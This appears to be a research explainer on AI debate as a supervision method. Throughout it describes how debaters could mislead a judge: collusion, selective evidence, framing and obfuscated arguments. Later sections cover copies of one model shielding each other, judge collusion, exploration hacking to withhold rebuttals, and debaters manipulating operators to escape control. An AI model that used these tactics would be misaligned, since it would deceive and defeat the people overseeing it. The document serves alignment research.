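# Zero-sum incentives in AI debate, and how debaters could still collude or mislead the judge

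## How AI debate works and how debaters could mislead the judge

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check by themselves. Two AI systems argue over a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which of them won. The rewards are zero-sum, meaning that one debater gains exactly what the other loses. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that zero-sum rewards would lead debaters to expose each other's errors. Researchers have since tried it with people and with language models, and have proved theorems about idealised versions of it. Debate could fail if the debaters cooperate against the judge, or if one misleads the judge and the other fails to undo the effect.

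### Rewarding answers that the judge cannot check

Developers shape a language model's behaviour largely by rewarding some outputs over others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They can't perform others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. For some tasks, people can't judge even the result, because it is too complicated or its flaw is too subtle. OpenAI's plain-language announcement of the debate method, *AI safety via debate* (2018), gives the example of an agent that coordinates a large set of industrial robots. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect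 this difficulty to spread as AI systems match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks.

A judge in that position rewards whatever looks right. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model in training learns to exploit its judge's systematic errors. The model starts to flatter, brag or mislead the user because the judge wrongly scores those behaviors highly. Researchers call this reward hacking, or judge hacking when they want to stress that the errors are the judge's. A judge can be misled even if nobody intends to deceive it. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 AI judges rejected wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less often, on average, when the answers came with a plain, plausible explanation. Explanations written to persuade had about the same effect (12.5 points).

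### The 2018 game

The idea behind debate is to give the judge a second expert with a reason to find fault. In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters, conventionally Alice and Bob, receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing.
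5. The winner's gain is the loser's loss, so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

Once training is over, a user can stop at the second step and take the answer. The arguing is there to shape the model.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali is warmer, so a judge who stopped reading here would probably side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. The judge had forgotten about the passport and now favours Alaska. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater has no argument left that it expects to change the judge's mind. It shouldn't end just because the judge feels ready to decide, since a judge who stopped after Alice's objection would have chosen Alaska without hearing about the expedited service.

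The debaters in this exchange follow a single line of objection and reply instead of listing everything that bears on the choice, such as Bali's beaches or what Alaska is like in summer. If Alice, losing the argument about the passport, proposed Hawaii instead, she ought to lose the debate, because by switching she concedes that Bali beat Alaska. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go. The reason a first move is best lies in an enormous tree of possible continuations, but a novice can watch two strong players follow one branch to the end and count the score.

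In AI debate, a debater needs to refute only one of its opponent's points to win, whereas in competitive debating a speaker loses credit for leaving points unanswered. Letting a single refutation decide the debate works poorly for conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence, because any one of them is easy to refute. "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) suggests that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it has overstated it.

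### The central claim, and what the game settles into

Debate relies on what the 2018 paper calls its central claim, that "in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a story consistent with anything the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. But the judge has to recognise the flaw, so the claim depends on the judge as well as the lie. Irving and colleagues therefore call it an empirical question whether the claim holds in any particular setting. They also show that an idealised judge who never errs could use debate to settle far harder questions than it could alone. The empirical question is still unsettled. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises the experiments as showing gains in some settings and null effects in others.

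If the claim holds, the hope is that the game will settle into honesty. Such a stable outcome is called a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. In a shortened holiday debate, for example, Alice names a place, Bob names a place, and the judge can reliably rank any two. If Alice names anything but the best destination, Bob names a better one and wins, so Alice's only good strategy is to name the best place at once. But an equilibrium depends on what wins with this judge, whether or not it is true, so if the judge reliably falls for some trick, the equilibrium strategies may well include it.

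Developers would look for the equilibrium by self-play: copies of one model play both sides, and training reinforces whatever won. Programs have reached superhuman strength at Go and chess this way. Each improvement on one side makes the other side's task harder, and because the same model sits in both chairs, neither debater is much stronger than the other. In their 2026 experiment Kenton and colleagues trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. If a share *r* of the judge's votes went to the solver, the solver earned *r* and the critic 1 − *r*, so that six votes out of eight meant 0.75 for one and 0.25 for the other. (Strictly, such rewards are constant-sum, because they add up to one instead of zero. The equilibria are the same.)

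Self-play is not guaranteed to make debaters settle on honesty. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to refute lies because they no longer encounter any. One debater then returns to lying and wins for a while.

To find out whether the opponent contributes anything, experimenters need a comparison without one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions, but nobody argues back. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people are in the same situation whenever they decide whether to accept what a single model has told them. The experimental version is harsher because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues meant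 it as a worst case of RLHF. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, think that having to defend wrong answers probably makes consultancy easy to beat, and they also compared debate with a judge who answers alone. Showing that debate beats consultancy is therefore a smaller finding than showing that debate helps the judge.

### Who chooses the answers

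In the 2018 debate game, each debater picks its own answer, and if both pick the same one, they compete over who supports it better. The rules therefore don't require either debater to lie to the judge, which Irving and colleagues consider an advantage of the method.

Experimenters usually take this freedom away by assigning each debater a side. The 2018 paper does so in a small experiment with images, making one player honest and the other a liar, because if the honest player can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy. With human debaters, assigning sides also matters because both might otherwise choose to tell the truth. Language models, too, need to be told to defend their side. The prompt in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) orders each debater to argue for its assigned answer whether or not it believes it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but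 Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues gave one debater a true statement and the other a false one. They also required each to argue a consistent position, fearing that models tuned to be truthful would otherwise drift towards the same position in different words.

Some designs fall in between. In the "open debate" of Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, one debater defends the answer that the model would have given anyway, and the other gets the opposite answer. They left a version in which both debaters choose their answers to future work. The 2026 solver-and-critic game assigns no answers, but when the solution is correct, the critic can earn a reward only if the judge wrongly rejects it. In one of the two prompts they tried, the researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions, even though the reward penalises that honesty.

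Assigning sides to the debaters limits what an experiment can reveal, because one debater is always told to argue for the right answer. The experiment can measure whether a judge finds the truth when someone argues against it, but not how often debaters would lie if they could choose their own answers. It also rules out the case where both debaters settle on the same false answer.

### Collusion and misrepresentation

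That last case is one form of collusion, in which the debaters act together against the judge's interests, either by agreement or tacitly. Suppose a hospital asks two AI systems, Alice and Bob, whether to buy a program that schedules operations. Both notice that the vendor tested it only on weekdays. Alice recommends the standard licence, Bob recommends the larger one, and they argue hard about price and staff training. Neither mentions the lack of weekend testing, and the hospital buys the program and discovers the problem only when it uses the program on a Saturday.

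Misrepresentation means leading the judge to a false belief, and one debater can do it alone. Suppose Alice tells the same hospital, truthfully, that waiting times in the trial ward fell by a third. The ward had also hired two surgeons that month, which may explain the drop. Bob may not know about the surgeons, or he may use his few sentences on something else. Even if he mentions them, the judge may not be persuaded.

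Opposed rewards discourage collusion, because a debater that withholds a winning objection gives up reward. This is why Irving and colleagues insist on an adversarial game and warn that rewarding both debaters for honesty could let them collude on lies that sound consistent. Misrepresentation requires no such sacrifice, since Alice misleads the hospital in order to win. The judge may be unable to tell from the transcript which failure has occurred, because Bob's silence looks the same whether he is shielding Alice or failed to notice the objection.

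### Four ways to mislead a judge

How much an opponent can do about misrepresentation depends on the form it takes.

Debate should be best at handling **false statements**. OpenAI built a website where two people argue over whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, in front of a judge who cannot see it. Each debater may reveal one pixel and cannot fake it. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the photograph shows a dog, has to call the spot a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also leave some green above or below the spot. Bob has to keep adding lies until the two disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. The honest player tended to win, but the games were informal, and the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar. A falsehood that the judge already believes is harder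 to correct, because people are prone to belief bias, a tendency to rate an argument by whether it fits their existing beliefs.

**Selective evidence** is true evidence chosen to suggest something that the full evidence does not. The trial ward is an example. Psychologists call misleading people with true statements "paltering", and *JANUS* (2026) extends their work to language models. The danger is greatest when the judge sees only what the debaters choose to show. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the judges never read the disputed story, and the debaters could reveal at most about 1.8% of it per round on average. When judges heard from a lone human consultant, the researchers attributed 52% of the judges' errors to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent can quote the missing passage if they have found it and have room for it. But in 46% of the judges'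 errors in debates between humans, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

**Framing** changes how evidence is presented, through order, emphasis, length or vocabulary, without changing the evidence itself. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated debates about detective stories with known culprits and rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for instance by adding professional-sounding jargon. Across 369 human judges, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side. This is a real warning, but the figure pools four techniques, none of which had a statistically significant effect by itself, and one of them, the use of logical fallacies, goes beyond framing. The researchers had also kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge beforehand.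 Most important for debate, they left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not object to the manipulation.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, observe that even when the judge reaches the right verdict, the debaters have chosen which correct claims to present and in what order. Debaters could use this framing to influence what the judge believes about something other than the question being debated.

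**Obfuscated arguments** are the worst case because they contain a flaw that even an honest and willing opponent can't feasibly locate, and neither can the debater making the argument. Barnes and Christiano describe the problem in *Debate update*, after trying debates with human participants. The 2018 paper imagines a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long. Alice says that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, Bob defends the lemma, and they narrow the dispute until a judge who doesn't know the field can check one small inference. This works only if Alice can say where the mistake is. Suppose instead that Bob uses a model with ten thousand assumptions to argue that a dam will hold. Alice has good grounds to think it won't, since similar dams have failed, but she doesn't know which assumption is wrong. Whichever one she picks is probably fine, so Bob defends it and wins. She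 can insist that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound forecast.

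## Why opposed rewards discourage collusion, and when they do not

In the dam example, Alice would point out the bad assumption if she could find it, whereas a colluding debater has found the flaw and keeps quiet. Zero-sum rewards should make keeping quiet a bad choice for the debater. The argument for this is simple, but it relies on assumptions about what the debaters want, what they believe and how the judge behaves. A developer can accidentally break some of these assumptions by adding a rule that looks like an improvement.

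### What silence costs

Alice's and Bob's expected rewards add up to 1. Suppose Alice's answer has a flaw that Bob knows about. If he says nothing, each has an even chance of winning, so his expected reward is 0.5. If he points out the flaw, he wins 80% of the time, so his expected reward is 0.8. Staying silent therefore lowers his expected reward by 0.3 and raises Alice's by the same amount. Even if the rules let Alice share her reward, she would gain nothing by persuading him to stay silent, because she would have to give him at least 0.3. That would leave her with at most 0.2, which is what she could expect if he spoke.

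A pact in which each debater overlooks the other's flaws is not a Nash equilibrium, because either debater could do better by breaking it. Game theorists call a one-sided change of strategy a deviation, so this is the deviation argument against collusion. In the formal model from *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), whenever the judge's belief shifts, one debater welcomes the change and the other opposes it, unless both are indifferent.

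The hospital example is slightly harder, because the missing weekend tests count against Bob's recommendation, the larger licence, as much as against Alice's. He gains nothing by mentioning them halfway through the debate, and under the 2018 rules he would lose if he switched answers. But if he opens with "don't buy the program yet" and cites the missing tests, he can beat Alice, and she could do the same to him. This works only because the debaters choose their own answers. If the hospital had assigned each debater a different licence to argue for, neither could gain by mentioning the tests.

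The deviation argument applies to objections that would persuade the actual judge, whether or not they are correct. If Bob expects the judge not to understand a flaw, he may as well use his turn for something else. A critic facing a correct solution also has a reason to invent a flaw. Letting Alice reply partly fixes this, because she can then attack the invented flaw.

### Trading wins over many debates

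People who would cheat each other once often cooperate when they expect to meet again. Two petrol stations on the same road can both keep their prices high because each knows that undercutting the other would start a price war. Debaters may meet thousands of times during training, which raises the concern that they will reach a similar understanding.

Petrol stations can gain by colluding because high prices bring the pair more money than a price war does. Debaters have no such surplus to share, since the total number of points is fixed at one per debate. Suppose Alice lets Bob win today and he promises to let her win tomorrow. Each collects one point over the two days, which is what two equal debaters could expect from competing honestly. The deal is also unstable, because once Bob has won today, he can compete as usual tomorrow, with an even chance of winning, and expect 1.5 points in total.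 The worst Alice can threaten is to compete as hard as she can, which she was already supposed to do.

Irving and colleagues argue that remembering earlier games doesn't change debaters' optimal play, because a debater does at least as well by treating each debate as separate. A debater that plays its best strategy every time can secure a certain average reward no matter what its opponent does, and the opponent can secure the rest. Since the total is fixed, neither can get more than its own share in equilibrium.

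Opposed rewards discourage collusion only if their total is fixed as the debaters themselves value them. Suppose a win today is worth 1 to both Alice and Bob, but a win next month is worth 0.5 to Alice and 1 to Bob. If each has an even chance in both debates, competing honestly is worth 0.75 to Alice and 1 to Bob. If Bob instead gives Alice a 95% chance of winning today in return for her deliberately losing next month, the deal is worth 0.95 to Alice and 1.05 to Bob, so both prefer it. Alice will be tempted to break the deal next month, although the prospect of further trades might deter her. Debaters that care only about the current debate have nothing to trade, which is one reason to train them that way.

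### Penalising both debaters when the judge is confused

A rule that gives neither debater a reward when the judge cannot decide is meant to make both try to be clear. In AI debate, it also gives them a shared interest in avoiding objections that are hard to explain.

Suppose Bob has noticed a fatal flaw in Alice's proposal. If he keeps quiet, he wins 50% of the time. If he points out the flaw, there is a 10% chance that his explanation confuses the judge; otherwise, he wins 55% of the time. His chance of an outright win is then 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495. If confusion leads to a draw worth half a point to each side, the draws add 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to his expected score, bringing it to 0.545, so he should speak. If confusion means that both lose, his expected score stays at 0.495, so he should keep quiet.

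| | Bob keeps quiet | Bob speaks; confusion is a draw | Bob speaks; confusion means both lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's expected reward | 0.5 | 0.545 | 0.495 |
| Alice's expected reward | 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.405 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Under the penalty, Bob's objection would leave both debaters worse off. He therefore stays silent out of self-interest, without needing any agreement with Alice, and the judge never hears about the flaw.

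More generally, let *s* be Bob's chance of winning if he keeps quiet, *c* the chance that his objection confuses the judge, *w* his chance of winning if it doesn't, and *d* his reward when the judge is confused. He does better by speaking when

(1 − *c*)*w* + *cd* > *s*.

In an even debate, where *s* is 0.5, a draw worth half a point reduces this to *w* > 0.5 for any *c* below 1. Bob should make any objection that helps him more often than it hurts him, however confusing it may be. If he gets no points when the judge is confused, the condition becomes *w* > 0.5/(1 − *c*). With a 10% chance of confusion, the objection has to win 55.6% of the remaining cases, and Bob's 55% falls just short. With a 30% chance, it has to win 71.4%. With a 50% chance, no objection is good enough. Giving no points for confusion therefore discourages debaters from raising the flaws that are hardest to explain, which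 a judge is unlikely to find alone.

The penalty does solve a real problem, because a losing debater has a reason to confuse the judge if confusion brings a draw. If Bob has only a 20% chance of winning, he could raise his expected reward to 0.5 by confusing the judge completely. Kovařík and Carey find incentives to confuse the judge or stall even in a very simple model of debate.

One could try to keep the total fixed by penalizing whichever debater caused the confusion. If Bob objected, he would then receive 0.495 and Alice 0.505, so he would still keep quiet. A fixed total prevents the debaters from sharing an interest in silence, but whether a debater gains by objecting depends on how the judge treats a difficult objection.

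Irving and colleagues suggest graded scores to discourage reckless arguments while keeping the rewards opposed. The judge gives Alice a score between −1 and 1, and Bob gets the same number with the opposite sign. When only winning counts, a debater who is behind will gamble, much as a losing Go player starts a large fight. Suppose Bob is heading for a narrow loss, −0.2, and could try a misleading argument that scores 0.1 one time in five and −0.9 otherwise. If only winning counts, the gamble raises his chance of winning from zero to 20%. With graded scores, its expected score is 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.7, so he should accept the narrow loss. The drawback is that the judge must also decide the margin of each win.

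Rewarding both debaters when both proposals look good fails in the same way as the penalty. If the judge likes both and gives each a full point, Bob gains nothing by exposing a flaw in Alice's proposal, and he risks provoking her into exposing one of his. Changing the procedure is safer than changing the rewards. For instance, letting the debaters cross-examine each other makes inconsistencies easier to expose without changing their combined reward. A good test for any new rule is to imagine two greedy and very clever people following it, and to look for moments when both would benefit from leaving something out.

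### Debaters that want something else

The discussion so far has assumed that the debaters' goals match the rewards developers give them. To make this true, developers have to ensure that each debater's only goal is to persuade the judge to pick it, and that it won't tamper with the machine that records the verdict. They then have to ensure that each debater argues for its own answer instead of joining its opponent in persuading the judge to reward both. Even if they succeed, the winning answers still have to be safe and useful. That depends partly on the question, since a judge who can check a mathematical proof may be very bad at deciding what humanity should do with the distant future.

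An opponent can help keep the arguing competitive and improve the answers, but it is a poor safeguard against tampering, which is a danger with any advanced AI system. Suppose one debater could turn its own circuits into a radio transmitter and hack something outside, and the developers were counting on the other debater to jam the signal. The developers should have prevented this long before the debate began, by confining the system, using one too weak to do it, or making sure its goals gave it no reason to try.

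Training a debater with a reward may not make it want the reward. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, expects that once an AI system is capable enough, a very wide range of motives would lead it to perform well in training, because doing so preserves its influence. Two debaters with such motives would compete for reward in every training debate, but their underlying aims might be compatible. For example, both might prefer a judge who trusts AI systems too much.

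*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues against relying on a lack of mutual loyalty to keep AI systems from conspiring. It gives two usual reasons, which it describes as plausible. One comes from logical decision theories, which tell an agent to choose as if it were also choosing for every agent that reasons the same way. Two debaters following such a theory could both keep quiet without communicating. The other is that AI systems might read each other's code and so learn whether a promise is reliable. Christiano doubts that code-reading will matter for early cooperation, because the systems will probably be so messy that they can understand one another only by studying behaviour, with the same kinds of tools that people use.

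Christiano's larger objection is that incentives are the wrong thing to focus on. He is answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI systems to cooperate in undermining the checks that people place on them. He thinks such checks can rest on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters towards whatever earned more reward. Developers can keep searching until they find an AI system that raises compelling objections to the proposals of others. Even if AI systems would like to cooperate, the checks fail only if the activities that people can verify, and so train for, don't work as checks.

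The deviation argument can therefore be read as a description of what training reinforces, as well as a prediction of what a clever debater will choose. The prediction fails if the debater cares more about something other than winning, but the description can hold whatever the debater cares about, because a debater that shields its opponent earns less reward than one that doesn't. However, training can reinforce only behaviour that occurs, and it may never reach an equilibrium.

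### Opponents who endanger the judge without colluding

Even perfectly opposed debaters may be dangerous. In *The "AI Debate" Debate*, Michael Cohen (2020) worries that each debater has a reason to trick the human operator into running code that takes over the world, replaces the operator and declares that debater the winner. The debaters disagree about who should win, but both push the operator towards running dangerous code. The discussion below the post compares them to two equally good basketball players who shoot at the same hoop from opposite sides, each trying to score first. Their shots often collide above the hoop, but if scoring isn't too difficult, one of them will probably score anyway.

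Cohen considers limiting how far ahead the debaters plan. Developers could start with a very short horizon and lengthen it until the system becomes useful. But the safe length may vary widely between topics, and a debate about how to stop the release of a dangerous AI system may be especially risky. He prefers to confine the person moderating the debate to a sealed room and end the debate as soon as they leave. Nothing that happens outside afterwards can then change the result, so the debaters have no reason to ask for anything to be done there.

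Irving and colleagues describe a related case in which Alice hacks the debate software so that she and Bob both win forever. They suggest that Bob could win by pointing out the hack, but he would give up an endless series of wins for one. Opposed rewards give Bob a clear reason to expose the hack if it would benefit only Alice or if he expects it to fail, but much less reason if it would benefit them both. Irving and colleagues are uneasy about this case too, because a system that is safe only because its debaters have stayed honest so far probably won't withstand a sudden betrayal.

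To guard against manipulation through text, they advise keeping statements short. They think one short sentence is unlikely to overpower a person's judgment, so Alice would need several turns, and Bob could expose the attempt before she finished. Developers might also notice that whoever speaks first has begun to win every time, but that would come too late if the first successful manipulation also let the debater escape control.

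### Different goals and different beliefs

Debaters can also stop being opponents because they have learned different proxies for winning. Suppose the judge picks Alice by pressing a button, which sends a current along a wire. During training the button and the current always go together, so a debater that cares about the button gets the same rewards as one that cares about the current. Alice learns to want her button pressed, and Bob learns to want no current in her wire. These goals conflict in every training debate, but both debaters can get what they want by persuading the judge to cut the wire and then press the button.

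Something similar could happen without any wires. If Alice has come to want the judge's praise and Bob has come to want his opponents to concede, both debaters get what they want when Alice concedes gracefully and the judge praises her for it.

If both debaters cared about the button, or both about the current, cutting the wire would satisfy only one of them or neither. But a shared stand-in may not be enough to prevent collusion. Suppose each debater wants the highest possible voltage in its own wire, and the judge has a single one-volt pulse to award. The debaters would compete for the pulse but cooperate to persuade the judge to connect both wires to a high-voltage supply. Their interests conflict only while the judge's switch can power just one wire at a time.

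Debaters whose goals are exactly opposed can still collude if their beliefs differ. If Alice thinks an object is chocolate, and Bob hates her and thinks it is poison, both will be happy for her to eat it. In a debate, they might propose to settle the verdict by a test that each expects to win. If each is 90% sure of winning, each expects 0.9 points from the test. Their expectations add up to 1.8 points, although the debate awards only one, so both would rather have the test than an ordinary verdict.

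Proposing a test to settle the debate may be the most helpful thing the debaters do, if the test bears on the question. But the test might be unrelated. For example, two debaters who disagree about a physical constant could urge the judge to build a machine that measures it and awards the debate to whichever of them is right. They would both support this only if they still disagreed after learning each other's beliefs, since a careful debater will consider why its opponent is so keen to bet.

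Using copies of one model removes most of these cases, because the copies start with the same goals and beliefs. They could still diverge during the debate, though it isn't obvious how if both see the same material. Divergence is easier to imagine if the developers give them different documents or tools.

### Unequal debaters

Copies are also equally capable, which matters because a strong debater may tell lies that a weak one can't refute. Irving and colleagues therefore assume that the two debaters are roughly matched.

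Speaking first or second may still give one copy an advantage. Developers can measure this, and Irving and colleagues list several remedies. The debaters could make their statements simultaneously, or hold two debates with the order reversed, though the judge would then have twice as much to read. The judge could also give one side a head start, as in Go, where the second player receives 6.5 extra points. These remedies only address speaking order. A false claim may still take one sentence to make and a page to refute, which gives the debater refuting it a harder task even when both debaters are equally capable and have equal turns.

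Another proposal is to let each debater see the other's activations from earlier turns, which are the numbers the other's neural network computed while producing a statement. Irving and colleagues expect this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. The same access might help debaters collude, because a debater that can see its opponent's intentions can check whether the opponent means to keep a pact. Letting debaters read each other's code raises the same concern.

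The debaters could also change at every step, with a new Alice and a new Bob competing to make the better statement. A later Alice would then have no reason to defend a lie told by an earlier one. But the judge would have to assess individual statements, and in Go, a novice finds it much harder to assess a single move than to tell who won.

### A judge who joins in

The deviation argument works only if objecting improves Bob's chances. A judge who wants Alice's answer to win can prevent this by ruling against Bob whenever he objects. If objecting brings Bob a reward of 0.2 and silence brings 0.5, he does better to stay silent. The debaters' rewards still add up to one, because that constraint applies only to them and not to the judge. Kovařík and Carey treat the judge as part of the rules of the game instead of as a player, so their model does not cover a judge with interests of its own.

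A human judge might join the collusion by giving in to two debaters who both ask for a reward. The simplest protection is to have the software calculate Bob's reward as 1 − *r*, so that no verdict can give both debaters the full reward. With an AI judge, the risk is probably greatest when the judge is another copy of the debaters' model or learns alongside them. Developers usually leave the judge unchanged while the debaters train, which stops it from learning to favour them but doesn't help if it shared their aims from the start.

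Irving and colleagues propose saving human time by training a model to predict people's verdicts, and checking it by having the model and a person judge the same debate. Such checks could reveal an AI judge that punishes good objections, if the person recognises the objections as good. They would therefore be most informative on debates where the developers already know about the flaw. Somebody must also raise the flaw in those debates, because the checks cannot reveal how the judge treats objections if its verdicts have already trained the debaters not to make them.

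### Two copies of one model

The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* notes that the debaters are usually the same underlying system. Whether the copies are opponents depends on what each one values. If the copy playing Bob values only Bob's reward, the deviation argument still applies. But the model might value both copies' rewards equally, perhaps because it regards both copies as itself. In that case, it is indifferent between exposing a flaw and hiding it, because exposing the flaw moves reward from one copy to the other while the total is always *r* + (1 − *r*) = 1.

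A copy may also care about its twin's reward, but less than its own. Suppose the copy playing Bob gives its own reward a weight of 1 and Alice's a weight of *b*. Raising the objection increases Bob's reward from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers Alice's by the same amount, so it is worth 0.3 × (1 − *b*) to Bob. This is 0.3 for a selfish copy, 0.15 for one that cares half as much about Alice's reward as its own, and zero for one that cares about both equally. A copy that cares equally will act on any other preference, however weak, so if it slightly prefers that the judge accept Alice's answer, it will hide the flaw.

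This is an inference from how the rewards add up, not an experimental finding, and it concerns what the model would choose if left to its own preferences. Training, however, works on each role separately. Suppose the model plays Bob eight times against the same flawed answer. It raises the flaw twice, earning 0.8 each time, and keeps quiet six times, earning 0.5 each time. The average is 0.575. A method that compares each attempt with the average will strengthen the two objections, which beat it by 0.225, and weaken the six silences, which fall short by 0.075. The model's indifference matters only if it means the model never raises the flaw, because training then has no objections to compare with the silences.

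Developers have to keep the two debaters' rewards separate. If they added the rewards together and gave the model the total, every debate would score one, and training would not favor any statement over another. Kenton and colleagues kept the rewards separate in their solver-and-critic game, and report that adding the critic reduced judge hacking. That would be surprising if the critic had simply learned to protect the solver.

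Two different models would be less likely than two copies of one model to regard each other's rewards as their own. But they would also be less likely to match in ability, to have learned the same stand-in for winning, or to share the same beliefs. A developer who uses different models so that the debaters care which of them wins has to deal with these mismatches some other way.

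## Detecting a debater that withholds a rebuttal in training

If the model playing Bob keeps quiet in all eight attempts instead of six, training has no objection to reinforce. Bob would still gain 0.3 by objecting, but the training data contains no example of that gain. The deviation argument shows that a better strategy exists, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will try it during training.

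### Rebuttals that never come up

*Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, an analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a hypothetical model that has discovered a previously unknown security hole in Linux. Developers reward the model for breaking into a Linux machine, but it keeps the hole secret to use later. As long as it never mentions the hole, training can't reinforce using it.

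The model doesn't have to be perfectly silent. Suppose Bob raises the flaw with probability *p* on each attempt, and training compares eight attempts at a time. The chance that he raises it at least once in eight attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸, which is 90% if *p* is 0.25 and 0.8% if *p* is 0.001. If *p* is one in a million, developers could run 10,000 groups of eight and still have only about an 8% chance of seeing him raise it even once.

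In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) use the term for a model strategically choosing what to try during training in order to influence what it learns. Their formal definition requires that the model almost never produce the behaviour developers want on some part of the training questions, and that it be able to produce that behaviour. The second condition separates a debater that hides a flaw from one that never noticed it. They suggest that a model may have a hidden ability if it behaves as desired after a slight change to its prompt or parameters. If the model playing Bob names the flaw when a user asks for an ordinary review of Alice's proposal, but never in a debate, developers have reason to suspect that it is withholding the rebuttal.

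The reward curve may not show that a debater is withholding a rebuttal. Bob can withhold one while getting better at all his other arguments, so his reward rises and levels off much as it would if he withheld nothing.

According to Redwood Research, exploration hacking is easiest when the model already knows which action would earn a high reward and when that action is very different from what it does instead. Random variation is then unlikely to produce the action. The rebuttal "Line 412 contains a back door" meets both conditions. But a model can also avoid trying arguments without knowing how well they would work. If Bob has ten plausible ways to attack a proposal and always uses the same one, neither he nor the developers will find out whether another works better.

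Jang and colleagues trained models to deliberately underperform and found that some resisted later reinforcement learning, so the problem is at least possible in practice.

### The 2025 safety case sketch

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sketched one based on debate. The hypothetical system does AI research inside an AI company, and the main worry is that it will sabotage the research, for instance by faking results. It works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, does work that would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. Another copy of the system advises the company's researchers but can't run code.

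The safety case rests on four claims:

1. Debate training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, so neither debater could gain much by adopting a different policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during deployment stops the error rate from drifting above a set limit.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

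The fourth claim requires a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can do only limited damage before developers retrain the system. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and 0.1% of them are bad, which is ten on average. If sabotaging the research would take a hundred bad actions, the agent is very unlikely to succeed in one run, even if it chooses its errors to do as much harm as possible, but ten runs working together might succeed. Resetting the datacentre makes this harder, although Buhl and colleagues note that the runs might coordinate without communicating, because they use the same underlying system.

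Collusion between the debaters threatens the first claim. Developers would check that training had converged partly by confirming that more of it brought little improvement, but this may also happen if Alice and Bob reliably hide each other's flaws. Buhl and colleagues think exploration hacking is the main way training could settle somewhere other than the desired equilibrium, though they call this mostly a hunch. They therefore require an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't missing much reward by leaving strategies untried.

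A reader of the version of the sketch that UK AISI posted online doubted that opposed rewards would be enough. The reader argued that sufficiently intelligent debaters might value escaping the whole procedure more than any reward within it, and cooperate to deceive the judge. Marie Buhl replied that she was worried about this too, and that the sketch used exploration guarantees to address it. A debater that ignores a flaw forgoes reward, so if developers can verify that it has little to gain from trying other strategies, they have some evidence against collusion. This approach is appealing because developers don't need to know what the debater wants.

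Buhl also worried about collusion between the debaters and the judge, which she said the sketch hardly addresses. The judge in the sketch is a model that simulates human judgement, and it could misrepresent that judgement to help the system in training. She thought that exploration guarantees might work for the judge as well, and that a judge much less capable than the debaters might be unable to hack its own exploration. But a less capable judge would probably be easier to mislead.

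An exploration guarantee can also miss a withheld objection if raising it wouldn't have increased the debater's reward. Suppose Alice's program has a clumsy design and a hidden back door, and Bob can win 80% of debates by attacking either. If he attacks only the design, he gets the same reward, and the judge never hears about the back door. Leaving it out starts to reduce his reward once Alice learns to write a better design, so developers would have to keep checking as the debaters improve.

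### Looking for unclaimed reward

Buhl and colleagues list six ways to look for an exploration guarantee, and say that they don't yet know how to obtain one.

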